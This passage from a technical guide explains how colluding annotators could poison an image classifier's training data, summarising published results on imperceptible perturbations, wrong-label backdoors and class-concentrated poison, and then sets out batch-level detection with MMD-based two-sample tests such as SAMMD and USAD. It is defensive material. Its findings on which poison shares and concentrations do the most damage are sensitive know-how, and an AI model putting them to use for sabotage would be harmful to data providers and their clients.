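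Larger changes did more harm. With changes of up to 25 levels, about a tenth of the full brightness range, the same 20% share lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy to 88.4%, and a 40% share lowered it to 72.0%. Zhe and Sakuma consider 20% too little for their attack and recommend at least 40%, but a loss of six points would still matter to a provider. Changes of this size are easier to see, so looking closely at a sample of the images is worthwhile. It can't catch the faintest changes, but it forces the attacker to use a weaker poison.

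Zhe and Sakuma also reran Fowl and colleagues' attack with this larger bound. Accuracy was 8.2% with every image poisoned, 87.2% with 80% poisoned and 91.9% with 40% poisoned. So the attack depends on controlling nearly all the data, even when the changes are three times as large.

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 concerns "unlearnable examples", a related kind of poison that people developed to protect their images from unauthorised use. Many add a pattern that predicts the label so easily that the network learns the pattern and neglects what the picture shows. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, tested them on pretrained networks, which have already learned from another large set of images before the provider trains them on its own. This matters for the factory because a provider with a few thousand photographs would normally start from one.

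Pretraining weakened most of the poisons. Six older methods, applied to every CIFAR-10 image, reduced the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained from scratch to between 11% and 41%. When the same network started from ImageNet pretraining, accuracy ranged from 23% to 83%, compared with 84.10% on clean data. Li and colleagues then designed a new method to overcome pretraining, and it lowered the pretrained network's accuracy to 14.40%, so a provider can't rely on pretraining for protection. The six older methods do not include the attack of Fowl and colleagues, so it is unclear how much pretraining weakens that one.

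Even the new method barely reduced test accuracy at the shares of the data that annotators might control. With 20% of the images poisoned, accuracy was 82.94%, compared with 82.97% after training on the natural images alone. With 10% poisoned, the figures were 83.06% and 83.13%. The older methods all gave slightly higher accuracy than the natural images alone, so keeping their poisoned images was better than deleting them.

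*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) seems to contradict this. It describes a method that lowers CIFAR-10 accuracy from 95.12% to 28.12% when it alters every image, and reports a noticeable drop at every mixture of natural and altered images. A drop in a mixture shows that the poison itself did harm only if accuracy falls below what training on the natural part alone would give. A drop measured from the accuracy of the full natural set also includes the loss from having fewer good images, which any useless data would cause.

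Benchmarks that compare many attacks also give reason for caution. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, found that the success of backdoor and poisoning attacks depended heavily on details of the test set-up, and that existing methods might not work in realistic settings. Qin and colleagues (2024), in *APBench*, tested attacks of the kind discussed here at various shares and judged them inadequate for protecting people's privacy. This result is mildly reassuring for a provider, though disappointing for someone who wants to keep their photographs out of a training set.

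### Wrong labels and other poisons

A competitor who wants to lower overall accuracy may do more damage with wrong labels than with altered images. In Dey and Islam's backdoor attack, changing 3% of the CIFAR-10 labels lowered ordinary accuracy by about three percentage points, even though the attacker was not trying to lower it. That is three times the loss Fowl and colleagues measured after altering 20% of the images. The comparison is loose, because the two experiments differ in training and in the attacker's goal. A proper comparison would test both kinds of sabotage on the same network and data, at shares from 1% to 20%. None of the mixed-data experiments above does this.

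Wrong labels are likely to be worse, though, because an adversarial picture of a hen labelled "hen" still teaches the network something true about hens, while a natural picture of one labelled "ostrich" teaches it only something false.

Wrong labels also do more harm when they agree with each other. Suppose 20% of the pictures in each of ten classes have wrong labels. If the mistakes are spread evenly over the other nine classes, correct labels outnumber any particular wrong one by 36 to 1. If colluders all choose the same wrong class, the ratio is only 4 to 1. Wrong labels are still easier to catch than altered pixels.

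The table sets these results beside the older attacks on simpler models.

| What the attacker changes | Share of training data | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Images, by up to 8 levels (Fowl and colleagues) | 20% | Accuracy 94.56% → 93.65% |
| Images, by up to 8 levels, pretrained network (Li and colleagues) | 10% | Accuracy 84.10% → 83.06% |
| Images, by up to 25 levels (Zhe and Sakuma) | 20% | Accuracy 94.2% → 88.4% |
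| Labels, to install a backdoor (Dey and Islam) | 3% | About 3 points of accuracy lost; backdoor works on 99.7% of triggered images |
| Wording of spam messages (Barreno and colleagues) | 1% | Legitimate mail classified as legitimate 97% → 47% |
| One specially designed digit with a wrong label (Biggio and colleagues) | 1% | Error rate 2–5% → 15–20% |

The most dramatic results from poisoning 1% of the data come from two attacks on much simpler models than today's image networks, and neither attacker had to keep the changes imperceptible. Zhe and Sakuma say backdoors and attacks on a few chosen test items usually require poisoning less than 10% of the data.

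### When the poison falls on one category

All the image results so far come from poison spread across every class. A colluder who supplies most of one category can do far more damage to that category.

Fowl and colleagues showed this with face recognition. They picked 50 people at random from a data set of 10,575 and altered only those people's training photographs. When they trained a network on the whole data set, its accuracy on the 50 fell from 86% to 8%. The 50 are less than 0.5% of the people, so if everyone has about the same number of test photographs, average accuracy over the whole set would fall by less than 0.4 points. A provider that looked only at the average would see almost no change.

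*Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 with a newer poison. When only the bird images or only several chosen classes were poisoned, accuracy on the poisoned classes fell to nearly 0% and the other classes were largely unaffected.

This fits the explanation for why natural images prevent a collapse. The networks had plenty of natural training images, but none showed the people or classes under attack, so none corrected what the networks had learned about them.

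The factory data could easily be lopsided in this way, because dangerous situations are rare. Suppose that 250 of the provider's 10,000 photographs show high risk, and that one annotator at a badly run site took 200 of these. That annotator supplies 2% of the data but 80% of the high-risk category. If accuracy on high-risk photographs fell as far as it did for the faces, and they made up 2.5% of the test set, overall accuracy would drop by only about two points, but the model would miss nearly every blocked exit, which is what the client needs it to find. The real loss would probably be smaller, since 50 natural high-risk photographs would remain in the training set. However, neither experiment tested a class that was mostly but not entirely poisoned.

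Adversarial photographs concentrated at one site are less dangerous than those concentrated in one category, as long as other annotators photograph the same kinds of risk elsewhere. The model would still learn what a blocked exit looks like from the other annotators' natural photographs, although it might do worse on anything peculiar to the colluder's site.

A provider should therefore work out each annotator's share of every category as well as of the whole training set, and have several people collect photographs for the rare categories. It should also measure accuracy separately for each category, on photographs that no annotator supplied. A small test set is enough to detect severe damage. With 25 high-risk test photographs, a fall from 86% to 8% means the model gets about 2 right instead of 21 or 22.

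## Compare a batch with trusted data

A provider that doesn't have the original images can compare each annotator's whole batch with natural photographs from a source it controls, then calculate how often the two sets would differ this much by chance alone.

### Why test a whole batch

A single altered photograph is hard to spot because natural photographs vary a lot. Suppose a network summarizes each photograph as one number, and an adversarial change raises that number by half the standard deviation among natural photographs. About 31% of natural photographs are already at least that far above the average, so one such value isn't enough to identify an altered photograph.

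Chance moves the average of 200 photographs by only about 0.07 standard deviations (1/√200). If the annotator altered all 200, the average would move by seven times that amount. Altering only a fifth of them would move it by 0.1 standard deviations, which the provider would often miss.

In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) tried batch tests on handwritten digits, Android apps and medical measurements. In most cases, 50 adversarial examples were enough for the test to detect a difference in all 200 repetitions. An annotator's poison would probably be harder to detect, since one of the main attacks on the digits made large changes, shifting pixels by up to about 70 of 255 brightness levels.

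Batch tests also let the provider fix the false-alarm rate in advance. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that detectors for single images don't offer this explicit control, and that detecting adversarial examples one by one is nearly as hard as building a classifier that resists them. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of natural images would flag about 100 good photographs in a clean set of 10,000, and a person couldn't tell these from real adversarial examples by looking. However, a batch test doesn't show which photographs are altered.

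Zhou and colleagues developed their tests mainly to monitor queries to a finished model, but they suggest also using them to vet third-party training data.

### Build the trusted reference set

The trusted reference set consists of natural photographs whose origin the provider controls. The provider's staff can take them, or the client's staff can, since they know the factory and have no reason to sabotage a model their company is paying for. Photographs from annotators with good records are a poor substitute, because a colluding annotator may also have a good record. A few hundred photographs are usually enough to start, and the provider still needs annotators for most of the training data.

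The reference set should contain the kinds of photographs an honest annotator would submit. If staff take every reference photograph in one hall with one phone, the test will flag honest annotators who work elsewhere. Staff should visit several sites at different times of day, use the kinds of camera that annotators use, and save the files in the same format as the annotators. The provider should resize the reference set and the batch the same way.

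The mix of categories also matters. If 3% of the reference photographs show high risk but 40% of those from an annotator at a badly run site do, the two sets will differ even though every photograph is natural. The provider can draw reference photographs to match the batch's mix of categories. For a batch with 80 high-risk, 60 medium-risk and 60 low-risk photographs, it would draw the same number of each, or a larger sample in the same proportions. Matching relies on the annotator's labels, so the provider should check those first.

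A provider can also test each category separately. Grosse and colleagues found that they then needed 50 digits, rather than 100, to detect one attack. But a rare category may have too few photographs to test.

Annotators should never see the reference set. A competitor who had a copy could check an altered batch against it before submitting. The set can also leak by accident, for example when somebody illustrates the labelling instructions with reference photographs.

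### Find a feature extractor before the client's model exists

Pixel values are a poor basis for the comparison because a change of 8 brightness levels is tiny next to the differences between any two natural photographs. The change shows up much more clearly inside a neural network, so the provider passes every photograph through a feature extractor, a trained network whose inner outputs summarize the picture. Gao and colleagues use the outputs of a classifier's second-to-last layer, just before the classifier chooses a category.

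The obvious network to use would be the client's model, but the provider can't train that until it has accepted the data. Training it on the unscreened data first would be a mistake, because the network could learn to treat the poison as normal. There are better sources:

- A published network that somebody else has trained on a large, general collection of images. This uses up none of the provider's trusted photographs.
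- A classifier that the provider trains on trusted photographs of the factory. Its features fit the task better, but it needs more trusted data.
- An earlier version of the client's model, if the provider trained it before the current annotators contributed anything.

A provider that trains its own extractor must keep the photographs used for that training out of the reference set. Networks often respond differently to pictures they have trained on, so a clean batch of new photographs could look unusual by comparison. Gao and colleagues also keep the trusted sample independent of the data used to train the classifier. The provider also needs to set aside some trusted photographs to measure the finished model's accuracy.

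The extractor will probably differ from the competitor's surrogate model, which can weaken the test. Zhou and colleagues measured this for Gao and colleagues' test, using a ResNet-18 as the extractor and batches of 50 adversarial CIFAR-10 images altered by up to 4 brightness levels. The test flagged 43% to 99.5% of the batches, depending on the attack, when the attacker had computed the changes on the same network. It flagged 28% to 60% when the attacker had used a Swin Transformer, which has a very different design.

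Gao and colleagues reported that their test worked well with a mismatched extractor, but they paired two similar networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, and allowed changes of 8 levels instead of 4. The later result is therefore a better guide for a provider that knows nothing about the surrogate. As a precaution, the provider can repeat the test with extractors of different designs, as long as it accounts for the extra tests when it sets the alarm threshold. Tests designed for adversarial examples can also work better when the extractor is mismatched.

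### How a two-sample test works

A two-sample test is a statistical test of whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. Here, the reference set comes from a distribution P and the batch comes from a distribution Q. The test starts by assuming that P = Q, which is called the null hypothesis.

The provider then computes a test statistic, a number that tends to be larger the more the two sets differ. Even two sets of photographs from the same source differ a little by chance, so the provider flags the batch only if the statistic exceeds a threshold. There are four possible outcomes.

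| | Batch passes | Provider flags the batch |
|---|---|---|
| P = Q | Correct | False alarm (type I error) |
| P ≠ Q | Miss (type II error) | Detection |

The false-alarm rate is the probability of flagging a batch when P = Q. The provider chooses a limit for it, α, often 5%, before looking at the data, and this determines the threshold. The detection rate, which statisticians call power, is the probability of flagging a contaminated batch. The provider can't set it directly, because it depends on the size of the batch, the contamination share, the strength of the changes and the statistic.

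The p-value is the probability, if P = Q, of getting a statistic at least as large as the one observed. Flagging every batch with a p-value of α or less is equivalent to using a threshold on the statistic, but the p-value also shows how unusual the batch is.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Gao and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a statistic from *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012). The test looks for a smooth function that takes high values on one set and low values on the other. The MMD is the largest difference between a function's averages on the two sets, across all functions in a chosen family.

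Nobody has to search through the functions one by one. For a suitable family, the squared MMD depends only on how similar pairs of items are:

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)].

Here x and x′ are independent draws from P, y and y′ are independent draws from Q, and E is the average over all such draws. The kernel k scores how similar two items are. A typical kernel gives identical items a score of 1, and the score falls towards 0 as the distance between their features grows.

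The first term is the average similarity between two reference photographs, and the second is the average similarity between two photographs from the annotator. The third is the average similarity between a reference photograph and a submitted one, which the formula subtracts twice. If both sets come from the same distribution, all three averages are equal and MMD² is zero. If the photographs in each set resemble each other more than they resemble those in the other set, MMD² is positive.

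With some kernels, MMD can be zero for two different distributions. Gretton and colleagues give the example of a polynomial kernel of degree two, which can't distinguish two distributions with the same average and spread. A kernel is characteristic if MMD is zero only when P and Q are identical. The widely used Gaussian kernel is characteristic, but that doesn't guarantee good results with a batch of ordinary size.

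The provider has only samples, so it has to estimate MMD². With m reference photographs x₁, …, xₘ and n submitted ones y₁, …, yₙ, the usual estimate is

MMD² ≈ [1 / m(m − 1)] Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1 / n(n − 1)] Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2 / mn] Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ),

where the first two sums leave out the similarity of an item to itself. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. It can be slightly negative, although the true value can't. A simpler version includes the self-similarities, which push the estimate up. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) describes that version as biased but consistent, so its error disappears as the samples grow.

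The batch and the trusted set don't have to be the same size. Wei, Jalali and Sutherland (2025) note that methods for choosing a kernel often assume equal sizes, which can force people to discard good data. In *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics*, they extend the theory to unequal sizes so that people can use all their data.

A larger reference set helps only up to a point, though. When the batch is clean, the chance variation in the estimate is roughly proportional to 1/m + 1/n. For a batch of 200 photographs, increasing the reference set from 200 to 1,000 cuts this variation by 40%, and no larger set could cut it by more than half.

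### The permutation test

An MMD² of 0.02 might be large for one kernel and set of photographs and small for another. To find out, the provider can use a permutation test, which compares the real result with results from random regroupings of the same photographs:

1. Compute MMD² between the reference set and the batch.
2. Put all the photographs into one pool.
3. Shuffle the pool and divide it into a mock reference set and a mock batch of the original sizes.
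4. Compute MMD² between the two mock sets.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, for example 999.
6. Count the shuffles that gave an MMD² at least as large as the real one, add 1, and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1. The result is the p-value.
7. Flag the batch if the p-value is no larger than α.

If the batch comes from the same distribution as the reference set, the real grouping of photographs is equivalent to a random one, so its MMD² has at most a 5% chance of ranking among the top 5%. *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) accordingly describes the permutation test as having an exact false-alarm rate. The provider doesn't need a formula for how MMD² varies by chance. If it has matched the categories in the two sets, it should shuffle photographs only within each category so that the mock sets keep the same mix of categories.

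The added 1 in step 6 counts the real grouping. Zhou and colleagues show that this keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α for any number of shuffles. But the smallest possible p-value with n shuffles is 1/(n + 1), so a provider needs at least 19 shuffles to flag anything at α = 5% and 99 at α = 1%.

The test takes little computation. A reference set of 400 photographs and a batch of 200 contain 179,700 pairs in total. The provider computes each pair's similarity once and reuses it for every shuffle, because shuffling changes only whether a pair falls within one set or across both.

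Zhou and colleagues measured the false-alarm rates of seven tests, including the one by Gao and colleagues, on clean batches of 50 CIFAR-10 images. With α set to 5%, the tests flagged between 3% and 6% of the batches. These batches came from the same image collection as the reference set, so the result doesn't apply to batches from an honest annotator who uses a different camera or site.

The guarantee also requires the photographs to be independent. Twenty photographs of one doorway, taken within a minute, contain much less information than twenty taken separately. If a batch contains many near-duplicates, an ordinary permutation test will raise false alarms at a rate above α, as Gao and colleagues warn for dependent data in general. A simple remedy is to pick one photograph at random from each burst and test only those.

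### An example worked by hand

Suppose the feature extractor gives one number per photograph. Four trusted photographs have the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, and four submitted ones have the values 6, 7, 8 and 9. For the kernel, take

k(a, b) = 2^(−|a − b|),

so identical values score 1 and the similarity halves with each unit of distance. This is a form of the Laplace kernel, which is characteristic.

The four trusted values form six pairs. Three of these pairs are 1 apart, two are 2 apart and one is 3 apart, so their average similarity is

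(3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.125) / 6 = 0.354.

The submitted values have the same spacing and therefore the same average. Sixteen pairs consist of one trusted and one submitted value. These values are between 2 and 8 apart, and the similarities add up to 0.879, which gives an average of 0.055. The estimate is

MMD² = 0.354 + 0.354 − 2 × 0.055 = 0.598.

There are only 70 ways to divide eight values into a first and a second group of four, so the provider can compute MMD² for every split instead of shuffling at random. The p-value is the share of the 70 splits, including the real one, whose MMD² is at least 0.598.

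| Trusted values in the first group | Number of splits | MMD² |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (the real split) | 1 | 0.598 |
| 3 | 16 | −0.071 to 0.224 |
| 2 | 36 | −0.236 to 0.117 |
| 1 | 16 | −0.071 to 0.224 |
| 0 (the groups change places) | 1 | 0.598 |

Only two splits reach 0.598, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.029. The provider would flag this batch at α = 5%.

No batch of four could get a lower p-value against four trusted values. MMD² stays the same when the two groups are swapped, so the real split always ties with the split with the groups swapped. The provider could therefore never flag the submitted values at α = 1%, however extreme they were. With three trusted and three submitted values, there are only 20 splits, and the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, too large to flag anything even at 5%. This limit doesn't matter with realistic numbers. There are about 2 × 10⁴⁰ ways to divide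 150 photographs into groups of 100 and 50, so the provider has to sample the splits at random.

Including the self-similarities would raise the estimate from 0.598 to 0.921. It would also raise the figures for the other splits without changing their order, so the p-value would still be 2/70.

Now suppose the annotator altered only half of the photographs, and the submitted values are 2, 3, 8 and 9. The average similarity is still 0.354 among the trusted values. It is 0.178 among the submitted ones and 0.292 between the two sets, so

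MMD² = 0.354 + 0.178 − 2 × 0.292 = −0.052.

Of the 70 splits, 34 give an MMD² at least this large, so the p-value is 34/70, or 0.49, and the batch passes easily. The two sources may still be very different. If one produced the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often and the other produced 2, 3, 8 and 9 equally often, the true MMD² would be 0.315, but four values from each source are too few to detect the difference.

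### What a result means

A low p-value is evidence that the batch differs from the reference set, but it doesn't show that anyone tampered with the photographs. The test can also detect innocent differences. Gretton and colleagues, for example, proposed using it to check whether biologists can pool gene measurements from two laboratories, since differences in procedure may make them incompatible.

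Harmless changes to images can raise MMD as much as an attack does. Grosse and colleagues measured an MMD of 0.105 between unaltered training and test digits. An attack that changed pixels by up to about 18 brightness levels raised it to 0.281, but mirroring the digits raised it to 0.306. A different camera or site could also cause a flag, so a provider should treat one as a reason to investigate.

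A p-value of 0.03 means that a batch from the same distribution as the reference set would differ from it at least this much about 3% of the time. It does not mean that there is a 3% chance that the annotator is honest. That chance also depends on how common colluders are, how often the test detects them, and how often honest annotators' photographs differ from the reference set for other reasons.

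A batch with planted adversarial examples can still give a high p-value if the batch is too small, the annotator altered too few of the photographs, or the changes hardly affect the chosen features. Grosse and colleagues found one attack on handwritten digits that changed about one pixel per image on average. It left MMD at 0.100, about the same as for unaltered digits, and the test could not reliably detect the attack even with 500 altered digits.

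Natural photographs with wrong labels will also pass, unless the provider tests each category separately and the wrong labels make the categories look different.

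## Choose a test that responds to adversarial examples

A permutation test limits false alarms with any statistic, but its detection rate depends heavily on which statistic the provider computes. With a poor one, a batch made up entirely of adversarial examples can still pass. This became clear in a dispute about MMD that began in 2017.

### The dispute over MMD

Grosse and colleagues applied a Gaussian kernel directly to the inputs, such as the pixels of handwritten digits. About 95% of clean sets passed their test, as expected with a 5% false-alarm rate. With ten adversarial examples, the test always detected an attack on a support vector machine. It needed 100 to detect an attack on a neural network that changed about 16 of the 784 pixels in each digit.

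Carlini and Wagner (2017) found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* that the MMD test failed to flag even a set of 100 adversarial images when they used a stronger attack. Grosse and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that their approach is vulnerable to optimisation-based attacks, though these take more computation.

Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with six attacks, and the Gaussian test failed there too. MMD with a Gaussian kernel is zero only if two distributions are identical, so either natural and adversarial images have the same distribution or the test made poor use of a few hundred images. Gao and colleagues argue that the test was at fault, because its kernel compared pixels, nobody had tuned one of the kernel's settings, and its method of computing p-values assumed independent images.

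### Compare features instead of pixels

A Gaussian kernel scores the similarity of two images as

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2w²),

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between them and the bandwidth w sets how quickly similarity falls as distance grows.

Rough arithmetic shows why this works badly on pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If they run from 0 to 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.25, two unrelated images are typically about 20 apart. Changing every value by 8 brightness levels moves an image by only 1.7. The direction of this move is usually unrelated to the differences between images, so the distance to any other image changes by less than half a percent, and the similarities in the MMD formula hardly change either.

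Gao and colleagues replaced this kernel with

k(x, y) = [(1 − β) · s(x, y) + β] · q(x, y).

Here s is a Gaussian kernel on the features that a classifier trained on natural images computes in its second-to-last layer, q is a Gaussian kernel on the pixels, and β is a number between 0 and 1. If two photographs have a feature similarity of 0.8 and a pixel similarity of 0.9, and β is 0.1, the kernel gives (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1) × 0.9 = 0.74.

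The pixel kernel performed badly, but it is still needed because a classifier discards information, so two different images can have the same features. A kernel on features alone could miss a difference between two distributions that lies entirely in what the classifier discards. Adding β and multiplying by q makes the whole kernel characteristic, so it can also detect such a difference.

Features help because adversarial changes are designed to alter them. In Gao and colleagues' plots, the features of natural images form a separate cluster for each class, but those of adversarial images do not. Gao and colleagues also measured MMD at several layers of a ResNet-18 and found that natural and adversarial images differed more in the late layers than in the early ones.

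Classifier features improve detection even when the test has the other two repairs, a tuned kernel and a corrected way of computing p-values. Gao and colleagues compared their test with versions that had both repairs but used pixels instead of classifier features, and their test detected more.

Features can also be too sensitive. Gao and colleagues tried two kinds that other researchers use to detect single adversarial images. One describes how an image's neighbours are arranged, and the other measures how far the image lies from the centres of the classes. With either kind, the test flagged natural images much more often than the 5% limit allows. They attribute this to the features reacting to any small change in an image. A provider should therefore test a new extractor on pairs of clean batches before using it.

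### Tune the kernel for detection

The bandwidth also matters when the test compares features. If it is too small, each photograph counts as similar only to itself and the average similarities are all close to 0, and if it is too large, they are all close to 1. Either way, chance variation can easily hide a real difference between the sets.

The best kernel is not necessarily the one that gives the largest MMD², because a kernel can also increase the chance variation. For batches of n photographs and a reference sample of the same size, the detection rate is approximately

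Φ(√n · (MMD² − t) / σ).

In this formula, t is the alarm threshold, σ describes how much the estimate of MMD² varies by chance when the two distributions differ, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. (The full version in Gao and colleagues' paper has another constant that allows for dependence between images.)

Suppose that n is 100 and the threshold is 0.01. A kernel with MMD² = 0.02 and σ = 0.1 detects Φ(1) = 84% of contaminated batches. Another kernel has a larger MMD² of 0.03, but its σ is 0.3, so it detects only Φ(0.67) = 75%. As batches grow, the threshold shrinks towards zero and the ratio

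J = MMD² / σ

determines the detection rate. Gao and colleagues tune β and the two bandwidths to make J as large as possible.

The provider has to estimate both parts of J from samples. For each pair of positions i and j in the two sets, it computes

Hᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − k(xᵢ, yⱼ) − k(yᵢ, xⱼ).

The provider estimates MMD² by averaging Hᵢⱼ over all pairs with i ≠ j. To estimate σ², it averages Hᵢⱼ over j for each i, computes the variance of these averages, and multiplies the variance by four. It then adds a tiny constant to prevent division by zero.

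The provider needs separate photographs for tuning and testing. Tuning to separate two sets exaggerates any chance differences between them, so testing on the same sets would flag too many clean batches.

Gao and colleagues tuned the kernel on 500 natural and 500 adversarial images and tested it on other images. A provider with a batch of 200 photographs has no comparable set for tuning. If it sets aside half the batch for this and the annotator altered a fifth of the photographs, it will have only about 20 adversarial examples for tuning and 100 photographs left to test.

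The provider could instead make adversarial versions of its own trusted photographs and tune the kernel on those, which leaves the whole batch for testing. *DDAD* (Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2025) tunes the same kernel this way, using clean images and adversarial images made from them. The kernel may then suit the provider's attack better than the competitor's.

### Allow for images that depend on each other

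The permutation test requires images to be independent. Gao and colleagues point out that adversarial images may not be, for example if an attacker makes several from one original or alters the images used to train the attacked classifier. They measured dependence in both cases with a standard score, which was about 1% higher than for natural images when the perturbation bound was 6 levels and 13% to 14% higher when the bound was 20.

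Their remedy is the wild bootstrap, a resampling method for dependent data. Instead of shuffling images between the two sets, it gives each image a random weight that may be positive or negative. The weights average zero within each set, so a real difference between the sets tends to cancel out and only chance variation remains. The test computes the weighted statistic many times and compares the results with the unweighted value. The weights follow the rule

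Wₜ = e^(−1/l) · Wₜ₋₁ + √(1 − e^(−2/l)) · gₜ,

where gₜ is a new random draw from a standard normal distribution. Neighbouring images therefore get similar weights, and a larger l makes them more similar.

The provider needs this correction mainly for bursts of near-duplicates from honest annotators. It matters less for catching a colluder, because flagging a batch that contains adversarial images is correct whether or not the images depend on each other.

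The setting Gao and colleagues used, l = 0.2, wouldn't help much with bursts. They chose it because it brought the false-alarm rate on natural test images closest to 5%. Each weight carries over less than 1% of the previous one, so the weights are almost independent. That suits CIFAR-10, where natural images are unrelated. For bursts, a provider would need a much larger l, such as 20, which carries over 95%. The provider would also have to keep the photographs in the order the annotator took them. Testing one photograph from each burst is still simpler.

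### The steps of SAMMD

Gao and colleagues call the resulting test semantic-aware MMD, or SAMMD. A provider would run it as follows:

1. Train a classifier on natural photographs, or obtain a trained one, and compute the features of every photograph in the reference set and the batch.
2. Split the reference set into a tuning part and a testing part, and do the same with the batch.
3. Draw small random groups from the tuning parts, estimate J, and adjust β and the two bandwidths to increase it. Repeat this many times.
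4. Fix the kernel and compute MMD² between the testing parts.
5. Use the wild bootstrap to find out how large MMD² would be by chance.
6. Compute the p-value as the share of bootstrap values that are at least as large as the real one, and flag the batch if it is no larger than α.

### How well SAMMD worked

Gao and colleagues tested SAMMD on CIFAR-10, on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They used six attacks:

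- FGSM changes all pixels in a single step.
- BIM and PGD take many smaller steps.
- C&W minimises a specially designed loss.
- AutoAttack combines several methods.
- Square needs only the classifier's outputs.

The perturbation bounds ranged from 6 to 20 levels. Most tests compared sets of 500 images, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 runs with 100 tests each.

SAMMD had a higher detection rate than six other two-sample tests for all six attacks on CIFAR-10, and it also did best across the range of bounds. It led on SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet too, although the Tiny-ImageNet results cover only PGD and AutoAttack. Adversarial images were easier to detect on SVHN than on CIFAR-10. With α set to 5%, SAMMD flagged 5.3% of clean sets on SVHN and 4.9% on Tiny-ImageNet, so its higher detection rate did not come from more false alarms. The plain Gaussian test flagged only 1.5% of clean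 sets on SVHN, so it was stricter than necessary.

These experiments settle the original dispute by showing that natural and adversarial images have different distributions and that MMD can detect the difference. They are weaker evidence about what a provider could achieve, because several conditions favoured the test. The kernel had already been tuned on hundreds of adversarial images, and the sets were larger than many annotators' batches. The researchers used only images whose originals the classifier had labelled correctly, and in most experiments the extractor was also the classifier under attack.

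SAMMD succeeded when the extractor was a different but similar network. Gao and colleagues attribute this to transferability, meaning that changes that mislead one network also disturb the other's features.

### USAD measures spread and reactions to noise

In June 2026, Zhou and colleagues published a different kind of test, uncertainty-aware statistical adversarial detection (USAD). They argue that MMD responds mainly to a shift in the average position of the features. In small batches, it can miss adversarial images whose features have nearly the same average but a different spread. When they compared clean and adversarial batches, feature variance clearly separated the two, while the MMD values overlapped.

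USAD combines two statistics. Variance discrepancy (VD) measures whether the photographs in the batch differ from each other more, or less, than those in the reference set do. For a kernel that gives identical items a score of 1, the spread of a set S is

V(S) = 1 − (average similarity between different items in S),

and

VD = (V(reference set) − V(batch))².

VD uses the two within-set averages from the MMD formula, but not the similarity between the sets. In the previous section's examples, the trusted values 1, 2, 3 and 4 have an average similarity of 0.354, so their spread is 0.646. The submitted values 6, 7, 8 and 9 have the same spread, so VD is zero, although MMD easily distinguishes the two sets. The half-altered batch 2, 3, 8 and 9 has a spread of 0.822, which gives a VD of 0.031, whereas its MMD² estimate was slightly negative. Four values are still too few for an alarm, since 44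 of the 70 possible splits give a VD at least this large.

The other statistic is perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD), which measures how the features react to random noise. An adversarial change often leaves an image close to a boundary between two classes, where a little noise may have a larger effect on its features. To compute PCD, the provider takes these steps:

1. Make 200 copies of each photograph and add faint random noise to every copy, with a standard deviation of one brightness level.
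2. Compute the features of each copy.
3. Summarise how they vary in a covariance matrix, a table that records how much each feature varies and which features vary together.
4. Compare the matrices from the batch with those from the reference set, using the MMD formula with a kernel for matrices.

Zhou and colleagues used simulated data to check that VD and PCD measure different things. Spreading the points out without moving them closer to the class boundary raised VD from 0.004 to 0.218 and left PCD at zero. Moving the points towards the boundary while keeping the spread fixed raised PCD from zero to 1.64 and left VD at about 0.003.

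The results on real attacks were similar but less clear-cut. When attacks could change each pixel by at most one brightness level, VD detected 79% of batches from FGSM, which changed the spread of CIFAR-10 features the most, and 26% of batches from AutoAttack, which changed it the least.

To combine the statistics, USAD puts them into a vector T = (VD, PCD) and computes

Tᵀ S⁻¹ T,

where S records how the two vary, separately and together, when both sets are clean. If they varied independently, this would equal VD² divided by the variance of VD plus PCD² divided by the variance of PCD. In general, the formula also makes sure that evidence both statistics share doesn't count twice. To estimate S, the provider repeatedly draws two separate sets from its trusted photographs and computes VD and PCD for each pair. The false-alarm guarantee requires these photographs to be independent of the ones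 in the final test, so USAD needs a somewhat larger trusted collection. An ordinary permutation test then gives the alarm threshold.

Unlike SAMMD, USAD needs no adversarial images for tuning. Zhou and colleagues set the bandwidth from typical distances between clean images, and varying it over a sixteenfold range changed the detection rate by less than one percentage point. The provider can also use the whole batch for the test.

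### USAD compared with SAMMD

Zhou and colleagues compared the tests on batches of 50 adversarial images. They ran SAMMD with its default settings, and every test used the features of the network under attack. The table gives detection rates for a bound of 4 levels.

| Attack | SAMMD, CIFAR-10 | USAD, CIFAR-10 | SAMMD, ImageNet | VD alone, ImageNet | PCD alone, ImageNet | USAD, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
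| AutoAttack | 98.6% | 100% | 95.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| BIM | 79.2% | 100% | 46.7% | 94.0% | 95.3% | 98.9% |
| C&W | 47.8% | 100% | 49.1% | 100% | 98.9% | 100% |
| FGSM | 68.2% | 98.7% | 40.2% | 51.6% | 93.1% | 96.6% |
| PGD | 83.2% | 100% | 45.0% | 91.9% | 93.9% | 99.4% |

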